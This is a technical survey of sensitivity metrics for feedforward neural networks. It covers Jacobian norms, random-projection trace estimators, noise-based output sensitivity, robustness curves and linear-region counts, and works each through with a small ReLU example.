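# Sensitivity Metrics for Feedforward Neural Networks: Definitions, Normalisation and Comparison

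## What a sensitivity metric has to specify

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an output, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. A sensitivity metric measures how much the output changes when the input or the weights change slightly. Engineers have worked on such metrics since the 1960s. Some wanted to know whether a circuit with imprecise parts would still give the right answers. Others wanted to know whether a classifier would still work under noise or deliberate attack, or which of several trained networks would do best on new data.

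The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. This definition leaves open how large a change to make, which output to look at and how to turn the result into a number. According to a note under the entry, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. This contradicts the definition, so "less" is presumably a mistake for "more".

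Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find the same problem with robustness, the property of a network whose output changes little when its input changes little. They ask what counts as a small change in input and which output is meant. They conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, because it depends on what has to stay stable and against which disturbances. Sensitivity depends on the same choices, so two people can measure the same pair of networks correctly and rank them in opposite orders.

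### A network and its derivatives

A feedforward network computes its output in one pass through a sequence of layers, with no feedback loops. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The simplest feedforward network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Convolutional networks, which slide a small set of weights across an image, and transformers, the design behind current language models, are also feedforward networks.

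In a classifier, the last layer produces logits, which are raw scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the difference between that logit and the next highest. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Computing the loss therefore requires labelled data, but measuring how far the logits move does not.

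Most of the mathematics of sensitivity starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, taken at one input. If J is the Jacobian at x and δ is a small change to the input, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

For the logits of a ReLU network, the formula Jδ is exact as long as x + δ stays in the same linear region as x. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that a network composed of linear and piecewise-linear functions is itself piecewise linear. It splits the input space into regions and applies a single matrix and constant throughout each. Once x + δ crosses into another region, a different matrix applies and Jδ can be inaccurate. For the probabilities, the formula is always an approximation because softmax is nonlinear.

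A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ the 2 × 2 identity matrix, evaluated at x = (1, 1).

Here diag(2, 1) is the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first layer doubles the first input and copies the second, which gives (2, 1). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them. W₂ doesn't change them either. The logits are therefore (2, 1), and the network predicts the first class with a margin of 1. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

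### Six choices

Even for this network, a sensitivity metric has to specify six things: what to perturb, by how much, in which directions, which output to compare and with what distance, which inputs to summarise over, and what scale to measure the result against.

A sensitivity metric has to specify whether the inputs or the weights are perturbed. Perturbing an input affects only the network's output for that input, while perturbing a weight can affect every later output. If the inputs are perturbed, an experimenter can vary each pixel independently or vary only a few coordinates that describe the scene, such as an object's position. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026), which compares networks through their local sensitivities, starts from the premise that local sensitivity can summarise a whole network only after someone has chosen a family of perturbations and averaged over stimuli.

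A sensitivity metric has to specify how it measures the size of a perturbation. In an image of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 and changing a single pixel by 1 both give a perturbation of Euclidean length 1, but the second is a hundred times bigger when measured by the largest change to any one pixel. For errors in the weights, the metric also has to specify whether the error is a fixed amount added to each weight or a percentage of it. Choi and Choi (1992) derived formulas for both kinds in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*.

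Once a metric specifies how to measure a perturbation, there are three common ways to set its size. Metrics that use derivatives assume a vanishingly small perturbation and extrapolate to larger ones; Choi and Choi's formulas agreed well with their simulations when the weight perturbations were small. Other metrics fix a finite size. Robust accuracy, for instance, is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found within a fixed size. A third group looks for the smallest perturbation that does damage. Adversarial distance, for example, is the length of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class. A network may look robust at one perturbation size but not at another, so a curve over many sizes is often less misleading than a single number. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene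 and Harris, 2026) treats the network as a black box and proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on its mean squared error under a given input perturbation. The paper supplements this measure with robustness curves for comparisons within and between data sets.

The direction of a perturbation matters more as the number of inputs grows, and it matters a great deal for images. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixels. A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the sum by about 1. Adding 0.01 to every pixel is also a perturbation of length 1, but it changes the sum by 100. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the average effect of small random noise. The spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector, measures the worst case at a single point. A Lipschitz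 constant measures the worst case over a whole region, as the largest ratio of output change to input change in it.

A sensitivity metric must specify whether it measures changes in the logits, the probabilities, the predicted class or the loss, because these can change by very different amounts. With two classes and logits of (10, 0), raising the second logit by 1 lowers the first class's probability by less than 0.0001. With logits of (0, 0), the same increase lowers it by 0.23. A metric on logits has the same value in both cases, while a metric on probabilities is near zero in the first and large in the second. Novak and colleagues tried both and found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the logits.

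For some networks, the type of output determines how sensitivity must be defined. The Adaline, an early artificial neuron described in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990), outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Because this output cannot change slightly, *Computation of Adalines' sensitivity to weight perturbation* (Zeng, Wang and Zhang, 2006) defines sensitivity as the probability, over all possible inputs, that a weight perturbation makes the output wrong.

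If the output is a list of continuous numbers, the metric also needs a distance between two such lists. Euclidean distance is the usual choice, and it weights every output equally. *Beyond Activation Alignment* measures change by how well an observer could tell two stimuli apart from noisy outputs, so a change in a reliable output counts for more than the same change in a noisy one. When the noise is independent and equally strong in every output, this measure is proportional to Euclidean distance.

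A sensitivity metric also has to specify where in the input space it is measured. Novak and colleagues illustrate this with the functions x³ sin(x) and x. The first looks much more complicated, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is practically zero, while the second still rises steadily. They found something similar in a network that had been trained on images of handwritten digits and classified all its training images correctly. They measured the Jacobian norm and counted crossings between linear regions along three kinds of ellipse through the input space: a random one, one through three training images of different digits, and one through three training images of the same digit. By both measures, the network was much less sensitive near the training data than away from it. An average over random inputs would therefore describe the network's behaviour on inputs it never receives in use.

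How a metric summarises sensitivity across inputs also matters. A mean over test inputs can hide a few very fragile ones, while a maximum reflects only the most fragile. *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (2026) uses an intermediate summary, the root mean square. Its metric applies this to the derivative of the output with respect to one weight, over a probe distribution of inputs the experimenter has chosen. Squaring gives large derivatives extra influence.

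Scale is the choice that people most easily make without noticing. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten leaves the predicted classes unchanged but makes the logits and their Jacobian ten times as large. Similarly, converting pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, and adjusting the first layer to match, leaves the outputs unchanged but makes every derivative with respect to the input 255 times as large. A raw sensitivity of 5 therefore means little without a reference scale. Possible references include the size of the input, the margin and the spread of the outputs over the data. Philipp and Carbonell's nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) divides by the spread of the outputs.

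### How the early metrics chose

*Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2010) dates the subject to the 1960s, when the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow investigated how likely a network was to misclassify its input once machine imprecision and noisy input had disturbed its weights. Weights were physical at that time. In the Adaline that Widrow and Hoff built and described in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960), a machine about the size of a lunch pail, the weights were potentiometer settings and the input was a four-by-four array of toggle switches.

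The disturbance in that report came from learning on too few examples. An Adaline trained on only a few patterns ends up with weights scattered around the best ones. Widrow and Hoff measured the effect of this scatter by the misadjustment, which is the average increase in mean squared error divided by the minimum mean squared error. In one experiment they used 100 noisy three-by-three patterns of the letters X, T, C and J. The best neuron, adapted on all 100, made 12 errors. They then adapted the neuron on ten randomly chosen patterns at a time and tested it on all 100. Four such runs gave 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors. Calculated from these error counts, the misadjustments were 108, 58, 67 and 133 per cent, an average of 91.5 per cent. Their theory predicted a misadjustment equal to the number of weights divided by the number of patterns, which here was ten over ten, or 100 per cent.

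Misadjustment already specifies all six choices. The perturbation applies to the weights, its size depends on the number of examples, and its effect is measured on the squared error for the patterns to be classified. The result is averaged over random scatter and divided by the best achievable error, which makes misadjustment a dimensionless ratio, unlike many later metrics.

*Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors* (Stevenson, Winter and Widrow, 1990) extends the analysis from a single Adaline to networks with many layers of Adalines. It approximates the probability that an output neuron gives the wrong answer as a function of the percentage change in the weights. This probability rises with the number of layers but hardly depends on the number of neurons per layer, provided each layer has on the order of 100 or more.

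Choi and Choi turned to networks with smooth activation functions, where derivatives exist and an output can change slightly. Many different sets of weights can produce roughly the same mapping from inputs to outputs, but some tolerate errors better than others. Choi and Choi wanted designers to be able to measure this difference and pick a tolerant set. They began with the sensitivity at one specific input and then extended it to any input.

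*Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron to input and weight perturbations* (Zeng and Yeung, 2001) made the average part of the definition. It defined sensitivity as the expected output error due to input and weight perturbations, over all input and weight values in a given interval. *A Quantified Sensitivity Measure for Multilayer Perceptron to Input Perturbation* (Zeng and Yeung, 2003) defined it as the expected output deviation due to an expected input deviation, over all inputs in an interval. Both papers first found the sensitivity of a single neuron and then combined neurons into a whole network.

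In their 2001 analysis, Zeng and Yeung found to their surprise that as the number of layers grows, sensitivity may fall at first and then stay almost constant. Stevenson and colleagues had found that error becomes more likely with every added layer. The two analyses also differ on width. Zeng and Yeung found that sensitivity is highest at a particular number of neurons per layer, while Stevenson and colleagues found almost no dependence on width in large networks. Both sets of findings can be right because they concern different quantities. Stevenson and colleagues calculated how often a two-valued output flips when the weights are off by some percentage. Zeng and Yeung calculated how far an output moves on average when inputs and weights both change, averaging over possible weights as well as possible inputs.

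### Purposes that pull the choices apart

Someone defending a classifier needs to know its sensitivity in the worst direction, since an attacker will look for that direction. Tamponi and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as non-random changes, precisely constructed to make a wrong prediction as likely as possible. An average over random directions is of very little use to the defender, as the sum of 10,000 pixels showed. The output that matters is the predicted class, and the useful measure is the smallest change that alters it. The same question arises when an attacker can tamper with the weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives the smallest weight change that alters a prediction, using the margin and a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights.

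A metric for tolerance of ordinary noise should average over disturbances like those the system will meet, because blur, bad weather and sensor noise are not chosen to exploit a network's weak spots. Whether the average or the worst case matters depends on the application. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. A worst-case metric could lead the epidemiologist to reject a serviceable model.

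In low-precision hardware, rounding perturbs the weights, and the size of the perturbation is known in advance because the number format determines how coarsely the chip rounds. The designer wants to know the chance that rounding changes an answer, or the typical output error it causes, and input metrics measure neither.

Predicting test error differs from the other uses of a sensitivity metric because no perturbation need ever occur. The metric serves to indicate how well a network will do on unseen data, so any choice that improves the prediction is a good one. Novak and colleagues could therefore choose probabilities over logits by experiment, without arguing about which output matters more. They distinguish their average-case measurements from work on adversarial examples, which concerns highly specific perturbations and performance on a very small part of the data. They also limit their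 claim to image classification, where steadier functions seem to suit the task, and warn that this assumption may not be justified in weather forecasting.

The table classifies the main families of metrics by the six choices. The entries describe common versions, and individual papers depart from them. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values.

| Family | What to perturb | Size | Directions | Output and distance | Inputs summarised | Scale |
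|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input sensitivity (Frobenius norm, noise tests) | Inputs | Vanishingly small, or a set noise level | Random, averaged | Logits or probabilities, Euclidean distance | Mean over test inputs | Raw units |
| Local worst case (spectral norm, local Lipschitz constant) | Inputs | Vanishingly small, or within a set radius | Worst | Usually logits, in a chosen norm | One input, or a mean over test inputs | Raw units |
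| Global Lipschitz constant | Inputs | Any | Worst | Usually logits, in a chosen norm | Maximum over all inputs | Raw units |
| Adversarial distance | Inputs | Smallest that alters the prediction | Worst | Predicted class | Mean or median over test inputs | Input units |
| Robust accuracy | Inputs | Fixed limit | Worst found | Predicted class against the correct label | Share of test inputs | Input units |
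| Sensitivity to each input variable | One input variable at a time | Vanishingly small, or across the variable's range | Along that variable | One chosen output | Average over the data | Raw units, or the variable's spread |
| Average weight sensitivity | Weights | Vanishingly small, or a set absolute or percentage error | One weight at a time, or random | Output deviation, or probability of a wrong output | Average over chosen inputs | Raw units, or each weight's own size |
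| Minimal weight perturbation | Weights | Smallest that alters the prediction | Worst | Predicted class | One input at a time | Weight units |
| Sharpness | Weights | Set radius or noise level | Average or worst | Loss | Usually the training data | Raw units, or each weight's own size |
| Nonlinearity coefficient | Inputs | As large as differences within the data | Average | Network outputs, as predicted by the Jacobian | Average over the data | Spread of the outputs |

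## Measuring the average effect of small input changes

There are two main ways to measure how much small random noise in the input changes a network's output on average. One is to compute the output's derivatives at an input and use them to calculate the effect of the noise. The other is to add noise to the input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. The two methods agree when the noise is very small but can give different results when it is larger.

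### From random noise to the Frobenius norm

Suppose each coordinate of an input x receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance e, and call the vector of noise δ. To first order, output i changes by Σⱼ Jᵢⱼδⱼ. Squaring this sum produces terms of the form JᵢⱼJᵢₖδⱼδₖ. The average of δⱼδₖ is e when j and k are the same coordinate and zero otherwise, so only the squared entries of the Jacobian survive. Adding them up over all outputs gives

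E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ e Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = e‖J‖_F²,

where E is the average over the noise and ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Novak and colleagues use this derivation to interpret the Frobenius norm as a measure of average-case sensitivity. The root-mean-square (RMS) output change is the noise's standard deviation times the Frobenius norm. The argument doesn't need the Gaussian shape. Any independent noise with mean zero and the same variance gives the same result.

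In the running example, both ReLUs are active at (1, 1), so the Jacobian of the logits is W₂W₁ = diag(2, 1). Its Frobenius norm is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.236. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate has a variance of 0.01, so the mean squared output change is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and the RMS change is 0.224. This linear approximation is almost exact because a ReLU switches off only if the noise lowers one of the inputs by 1, which is ten standard deviations.

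By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is this Jacobian multiplied by the derivative of softmax. With two classes, that derivative is p₁p₂ times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Here p₁p₂ is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. The Jacobian of the probabilities is therefore 0.197 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−2, 1), and its Frobenius norm is 0.622. The second row is the negative of the first because the probabilities sum to one.

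Novak and colleagues average the norm over test inputs. Averaging the squared norm and then taking the square root gives the root-mean-square (RMS) norm instead. If two inputs have norms of 1 and 7, the mean norm is 4 but the RMS norm is 5. The RMS norm matches a noise test that pools squared changes over inputs, and it gives more weight to the most sensitive inputs.

### Estimating the norm without building the Jacobian

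Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute derivatives during training, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs in a single backward pass through the network. The full Jacobian of a network with C outputs therefore takes C backward passes, or 1,000 per image for ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, get around this with random projections. They draw a random vector v of length one, with one entry per class, and compute the weighted sum of the logits with the entries of v as weights. One backward pass from this sum gives the vector vᵀJ. Its squared length, multiplied by C, is an estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, and it is correct on average:

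‖J‖_F² = C E‖vᵀJ‖².

This follows because the squared length is vᵀJJᵀv, and the matrix vvᵀ averages to the identity divided by C over all directions. The average squared length is therefore the trace of JJᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by C, and this trace equals the sum of the squared entries of J. Hoffman and colleagues omit the factor C from their printed formula for a finite number of projections, although their exact formula and their algorithm include it. Code written from the printed approximation would return a squared norm C times too small.

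In the running example, a unit vector v = (cos θ, sin θ) gives the estimate 2(4cos²θ + sin²θ), which ranges from 2 to 8 depending on the angle and averages 5. An alternative is to fill v with random signs, +1 or −1, and drop the factor C. Every such vector gives the exact value, 4 + 1 = 5.

This also holds beyond the example. Statisticians call this way of estimating a trace the Girard–Hutchinson estimator. A review, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), compares random signs, vectors of fixed length and Gaussian vectors. In all three cases the variance is inversely proportional to the number of vectors, but it is larger for Gaussian vectors, so the review recommends the other two. *Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* (2016) gives the variance for a single vector and a matrix A, which here is JJᵀ. It is 2‖A‖_F² for a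 Gaussian vector and 2(‖A‖_F² − Σⱼ Aⱼⱼ²) for a vector of random signs, so with random signs the diagonal entries contribute nothing to the error. In the example A is diag(4, 1), so the variance is 34 for a Gaussian vector and 0 for random signs.

For a single input, the guarantees are weak. Under a bound in the same 2016 paper, it takes about 7,400 Gaussian vectors to ensure, for any matrix, a 95 per cent probability that the estimate is within 10 per cent of the true value. Computing all 1,000 rows of an ImageNet Jacobian would take less work. Random projections are useful because a sensitivity metric usually averages over many inputs, and independent errors at different inputs tend to cancel. Hoffman and colleagues expect the error to scale inversely with the square root of the product of the number of projections and the number of inputs.

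They tested this by adding the squared norm to the training loss as a penalty. With batches of 100 images, one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already trained with a single random projection and lost no accuracy compared with the full norm.

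To report the norm rather than its square, it is better to use more than one projection per input, because the estimate of the squared norm is correct on average but its square root is too low on average. The bias is greatest when one direction dominates the Jacobian. With ten classes and a Jacobian of rank one, the square root of a single unit-vector estimate averages 18 per cent below the true norm. Averaging the squared estimates over inputs before taking the root nearly removes the bias, but gives the RMS norm rather than the mean norm.

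A Jacobian with a few dominant directions also makes the ordinary estimator noisy. *Hutch++* (2020) reduces this noise by using some of the random vectors to find those directions, computing their share of the trace exactly, and estimating only the remainder at random. With m matrix products in total, the variance of the Gaussian version is at most 16/(m − 2)² times the squared trace. Its standard error therefore falls roughly as 1/m, compared with 1/√m for the ordinary estimator. Each product with JJᵀ needs both a forward and a backward derivative pass, so the method is most useful for networks with many outputs and when accurate values are needed at individual inputs.

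Networks with similar accuracy can have very different Jacobian norms. Hoffman and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with and without regularisers, which are additions to training meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. All the networks reached between 98.6 and 99.2 per cent test accuracy. The Jacobian norm was 32.9 without a regulariser, 21.5 with dropout (switching off random neurons during training), 4.6 with a penalty on the squared weights, and 1.1 with a penalty on the Jacobian norm itself. The networks trained with the Jacobian penalty also kept their accuracy best on test images with added random noise.

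### The average and the worst case at one input

Every matrix has a set of singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares, and the spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest of them. It follows that

‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂,

where r is the rank, the number of singular values that aren't zero. The rank can't exceed the number of inputs or the number of outputs. For the logits of the running example the spectral norm is 2, and indeed 2 ≤ 2.236 ≤ 2.83. The Jacobian of the probabilities has rank one, so both its norms are 0.622.

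Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use the ratio of the two squared norms as an effective rank. This ratio is 5/4 for the example's logits. An effective rank near one means the output responds to essentially one input direction. They prove that on sufficiently sparse training data, and with a limit on the size of the Jacobian and the constant term, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a Jacobian of rank one at every training point, so the two norms are equal there.

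Random noise has a smaller effect than the worst perturbation of the same length, even when the Frobenius and spectral norms of the Jacobian J are equal. A random perturbation of length 1 is spread over all d inputs, so its variance per coordinate is 1/d and its RMS effect is ‖J‖_F/√d. The images in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, have 3,072 inputs and ten classes. The worst perturbation of length 1 therefore has an effect of at least ‖J‖_F/√10, which is at least 17.5 times the RMS effect of a random one. The factor is 55 if the Jacobian has rank one. The two norms can still rank two networks in the same order, and they will if the networks have similar effective ranks.

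### Noise that differs between directions

The Frobenius norm determines the mean squared output change when the noise is independent and equally strong in every input. Real disturbances rarely meet this condition. A change in lighting, for example, alters all pixel values together. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the mean squared output change is the trace of ΣJᵀJ, which the Frobenius norm alone does not determine. In the running example, JᵀJ is diag(4, 1). Noise with variance 0.02 in the first input alone gives a mean squared change of 0.08, while the same noise in the second input alone gives 0.02.

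In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average the matrix JᵀJ over a dataset. They prove that this average determines the expected squared change for every noise covariance within a chosen family of perturbations, and that no smaller summary is sufficient. The trace of the averaged matrix is the mean squared Frobenius norm of J. Dividing the matrix by its trace removes the overall magnitude and leaves only how sensitivity is distributed across directions, which in the example is diag(0.8, 0.2).

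As a check, they tried to match corresponding layers of small, independently trained convolutional networks. With 768 perturbation directions chosen by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the full matrix identified the right layer 93.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.1 per cent with the allocation alone, so the overall amount of sensitivity carries information that its allocation across directions does not. A standard comparison of the layers' activations did about as well as the full matrix, at 94.4 per cent.

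### Adding noise and measuring the output

A noise test needs no derivatives, so it also works for a network that is accessible only through its inputs and outputs. The earliest versions, however, did not sample noise. Zeng and Yeung (2003) defined sensitivity as the expected output deviation over all inputs in an interval, and calculated it with approximate formulas as a function of the expected input deviation. Their simulations agreed well with the formulas. This approach needs no dataset, but the result covers every input in the interval, including those that would never occur.

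Modern versions sample both the inputs and the noise. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as

S = E_θ Var_{x,δ} [ (1/K) Σₖ (fₖ(x + δ) − fₖ(x)) ],

where K is the number of classes, f gives the logits, Var is the variance over test inputs and noise, and E_θ is an average over networks that differ in their random initial weights and training. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and averaged over ten training runs. Computing S took them 0.085 seconds per network, against 1.17 seconds for the Jacobian norm, because a noise test needs only forward passes.

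For an untrained ReLU network with D inputs, M hidden layers of H neurons each, and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, they derive

S = (D/K)(H/2)^M σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The noise enters only as σ², as the Jacobian formula predicts. The other factors can be huge. With CIFAR-10 images and four hidden layers of 500 neurons, S is about 12 billion at σ = 0.1. Such a number mostly reflects the scale of the weights.

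### A trap in the order of averaging

Forouzesh and colleagues' formula averages the changes over the outputs before taking the variance, so changes in opposite directions cancel. In the running example, the average change is δ₁ + δ₂/2, whose variance at noise of 0.1 is 0.0125. If the rows of W₂ are instead (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the logits become (3, −3), and any small perturbation moves them by equal and opposite amounts. The Frobenius norm rises to 3.16 and the RMS output change to 0.316, but S falls to practically zero.

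After softmax, S is exactly zero for every network, because the probabilities sum to one both before and after the noise is added, so their changes cancel.

Forouzesh and colleagues confirm the order in the formula in their appendix, where they state that they first averaged the output noise over its K entries and then took the variance over test inputs and noise. Yet they also report a correlation of 0.381 between test loss and "S after softmax", which would consist only of rounding errors if computed in that order. They must have calculated that value differently or correlated rounding errors with the loss. Their main results use the output before softmax, as they state in the conference version.

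Logits have the same problem in a subtler form. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, the margin or the predicted class, yet this common shift is the only part of the output change that S measures. S still tracks the total change if the changes in different logits are uncorrelated, because it then equals the mean squared output change divided by K². Forouzesh and colleagues make this assumption in their derivation for random weights, but it may not hold after training. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the optimal Jacobians that Walker and colleagues derive have rows that sum to zero at every training point. A classifier that reached this optimum would have an S of zero there for small noise, however strongly its individual logits responded.

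A safer version squares the change in each output before averaging:

mean over inputs and noise of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

Positive and negative changes do not cancel in the mean squared output change. When the noise is small, dividing this quantity by σ² estimates the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The mean square also includes any systematic shift. If noise lowers a logit by the same amount at every input, the mean square is positive even though the variance of the change is zero.

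### Robustness curves

Levene and Harris base their measure, θ, on the network's error. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the test inputs, compute the mean squared error against the correct answers, and repeat with fresh noise. θ is the smallest bound that the error stays under with a chosen probability, which is 95 per cent in their experiments. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

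Because θ includes the network's noise-free error, it measures accuracy and sensitivity together. For a network with a single output and small noise, the average noisy error is approximately the noise-free error plus σ² times the mean squared Jacobian norm. Levene and Harris also define a measure of sensitivity alone, the mean squared difference between the clean and noisy predictions. This measure needs no labels and is zero at σ = 0.

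A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the noise-free error, against σ. They computed the curve for five datasets, with σ running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and fitted an S-shaped Gompertz function to each one. They then ranked the curves with an index from 0 to 1, where higher values mean greater robustness. The table lists this index and the noise level at which each fitted curve reaches twice the noise-free error, with noise added to every numeric input.

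| Dataset | Noise level at which the bound is twice the noise-free error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| MNIST digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | above 1 | 0.28 |

The two columns rank the networks very differently. The network for cancer deaths is the first to reach double its noise-free error, but it has the highest index because the index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1 between its fitted floor and ceiling. For cancer deaths the ceiling is 242 times the noise-free error, so a bound 17.6 times that error is only 7 per cent of the way up the rescaled curve. For heart disease the ceiling is 2.2 times the noise-free error. The index compares the shapes of the curves, so readers who want to know how much noise a network tolerates need the curve itself.

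Even the curve depends on the noise-free error in its denominator. Levene and Harris tested the networks for cancer deaths and flu vaccination on their training data, which had only 31 points each. This tends to make the noise-free error small, which raises every ratio on the curve.

### Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

If the network will be exposed to a known disturbance, such as sensor noise, the test should use noise of that size. If the aim is to estimate the Jacobian norm, the noise should be small enough that halving σ barely changes the ratio of the RMS output change to σ. In the running example, this ratio is 2.24 at σ = 0.1, 1.95 at σ = 1 and 1.59 at σ = 10. It is already lower at σ = 1 because the noise often pushes a ReLU's input below zero, where its output can't fall any further. If the noise is too small, the difference between two nearly equal outputs may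 be mostly rounding error, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits.

The noise level must also suit the input's units. Levene and Harris multiply σ by the standard deviation of each feature, such as blood pressure or age. They add no noise to categories such as gender, and they round the noisy values of whole-number features. Clipping noisy pixels to their valid range, as Hoffman and colleagues did, makes the noise weaker than its nominal size. On a black pixel, clipping removes every negative change, which halves the mean square of the noise. The formula e‖J‖_F² then overstates the effect unless it uses the clipped noise.

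The number of inputs matters more than the number of noise draws per input. For small Gaussian noise at a single input, n draws estimate the mean squared change with a relative standard error of at most √(2/n), which follows from the variance formula for Gaussian vectors. With 200 draws, this error is at most 10 per cent, or about 5 per cent for the RMS change. But sensitivity also varies between inputs, and more draws at the same inputs don't reduce this uncertainty. For the same number of noisy runs, 1,000 images with one draw each give a more precise average than ten images with 100 draws each. When two networks are compared, using the same images and noise for both usually makes the estimated difference more precise.

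Estimating a percentile takes more repetitions than estimating a mean, since only five of 100 draws lie above the 95th percentile. If the question concerns an architecture or a training method, the experimenter also has to train several networks with different random seeds. Otherwise, a difference between two methods may be due to the seeds.

### Counting changes of linear region

The Jacobian norm measures the slope of a ReLU network inside one linear region, but not how far the input can move before the slope changes. Novak and colleagues therefore add a second metric, the number of transitions between linear regions along a path through input space.

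They give each ReLU a code of 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it isn't. The codes of all the neurons together identify the linear region an input lies in. They then place closely spaced points along a closed path and add up the number of neurons whose code changes from each point to the next. To keep the path near realistic images, they shift a test image horizontally one pixel at a time until it returns to its starting position, and interpolate between the shifted copies. The spacing has to be fine enough that no neuron switches on and off again between neighbouring points. Their experiments used about a million points per path.

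In the running example, the boundaries are the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. A circle of radius 0.5 around (1, 1) crosses neither line, so it has no transitions, while one of radius 1.2 crosses each line twice and has four. Transition counts avoid the Jacobian norm's scale problem, since multiplying all the weights by ten would leave both counts unchanged but make the norm a hundred times as large.

Transition counts have a different weakness. Replacing each hidden neuron in the example with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the function and its Jacobian unchanged but doubles the count on the larger circle to eight. Novak and colleagues found that the number of neurons strongly influenced the count, so transitions alone couldn't compare networks of different sizes. The count also treats a switch that barely changes the slope like one that reverses it. Adding up the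 changes in the Jacobian along the path would fix both problems, but they judged that this would take too much computation for thousands of networks. Transition counts are most useful for comparing regions of the input space within one network, or for comparing networks with the same architecture.

### Choosing the inputs

The main evidence that the choice of inputs matters comes from Novak and colleagues, who compared sensitivity along ellipses near the training data and away from it. They averaged results over 128 training runs of a 20-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer on MNIST. Sensitivity was uniform along random ellipses, but along an ellipse through three training images of different digits, it dropped sharply near each image. Points on the random ellipses had about the same norm as real images, so input size can't explain the result. Sensitivity was lower overall when the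 three images showed the same digit, presumably because a blend of two sevens looks more like a real digit than a blend of a seven and a four.

The drop in the Jacobian norm near the training images could reflect the network's confidence alone. Novak and colleagues measured the norm for the output probabilities, and softmax makes these change little wherever the network is confident, as it usually is on its training images. But the transition count, which doesn't involve softmax, also dropped near those images, so training had changed the arrangement of the linear regions as well as the confidence of the output. Maps of the region boundaries for a second network, made before and after training, also showed that the training images lay in areas with fewer boundaries after training. This is strong evidence for fully connected networks on MNIST, but the advantage of same-digit ellipses may not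 carry over to more varied images, where a blend of two pictures from one class need not resemble either.

The choice between training and test inputs seems to matter much less. Forouzesh and colleagues computed S on both for a few architectures and found practically the same value. They also point out that independent noise in every pixel may be an unrealistic disturbance, and that perturbing the factors that generate an image would be better. Noisy images also lie outside the data distribution, and the larger the noise, the more the test measures how the network behaves there.

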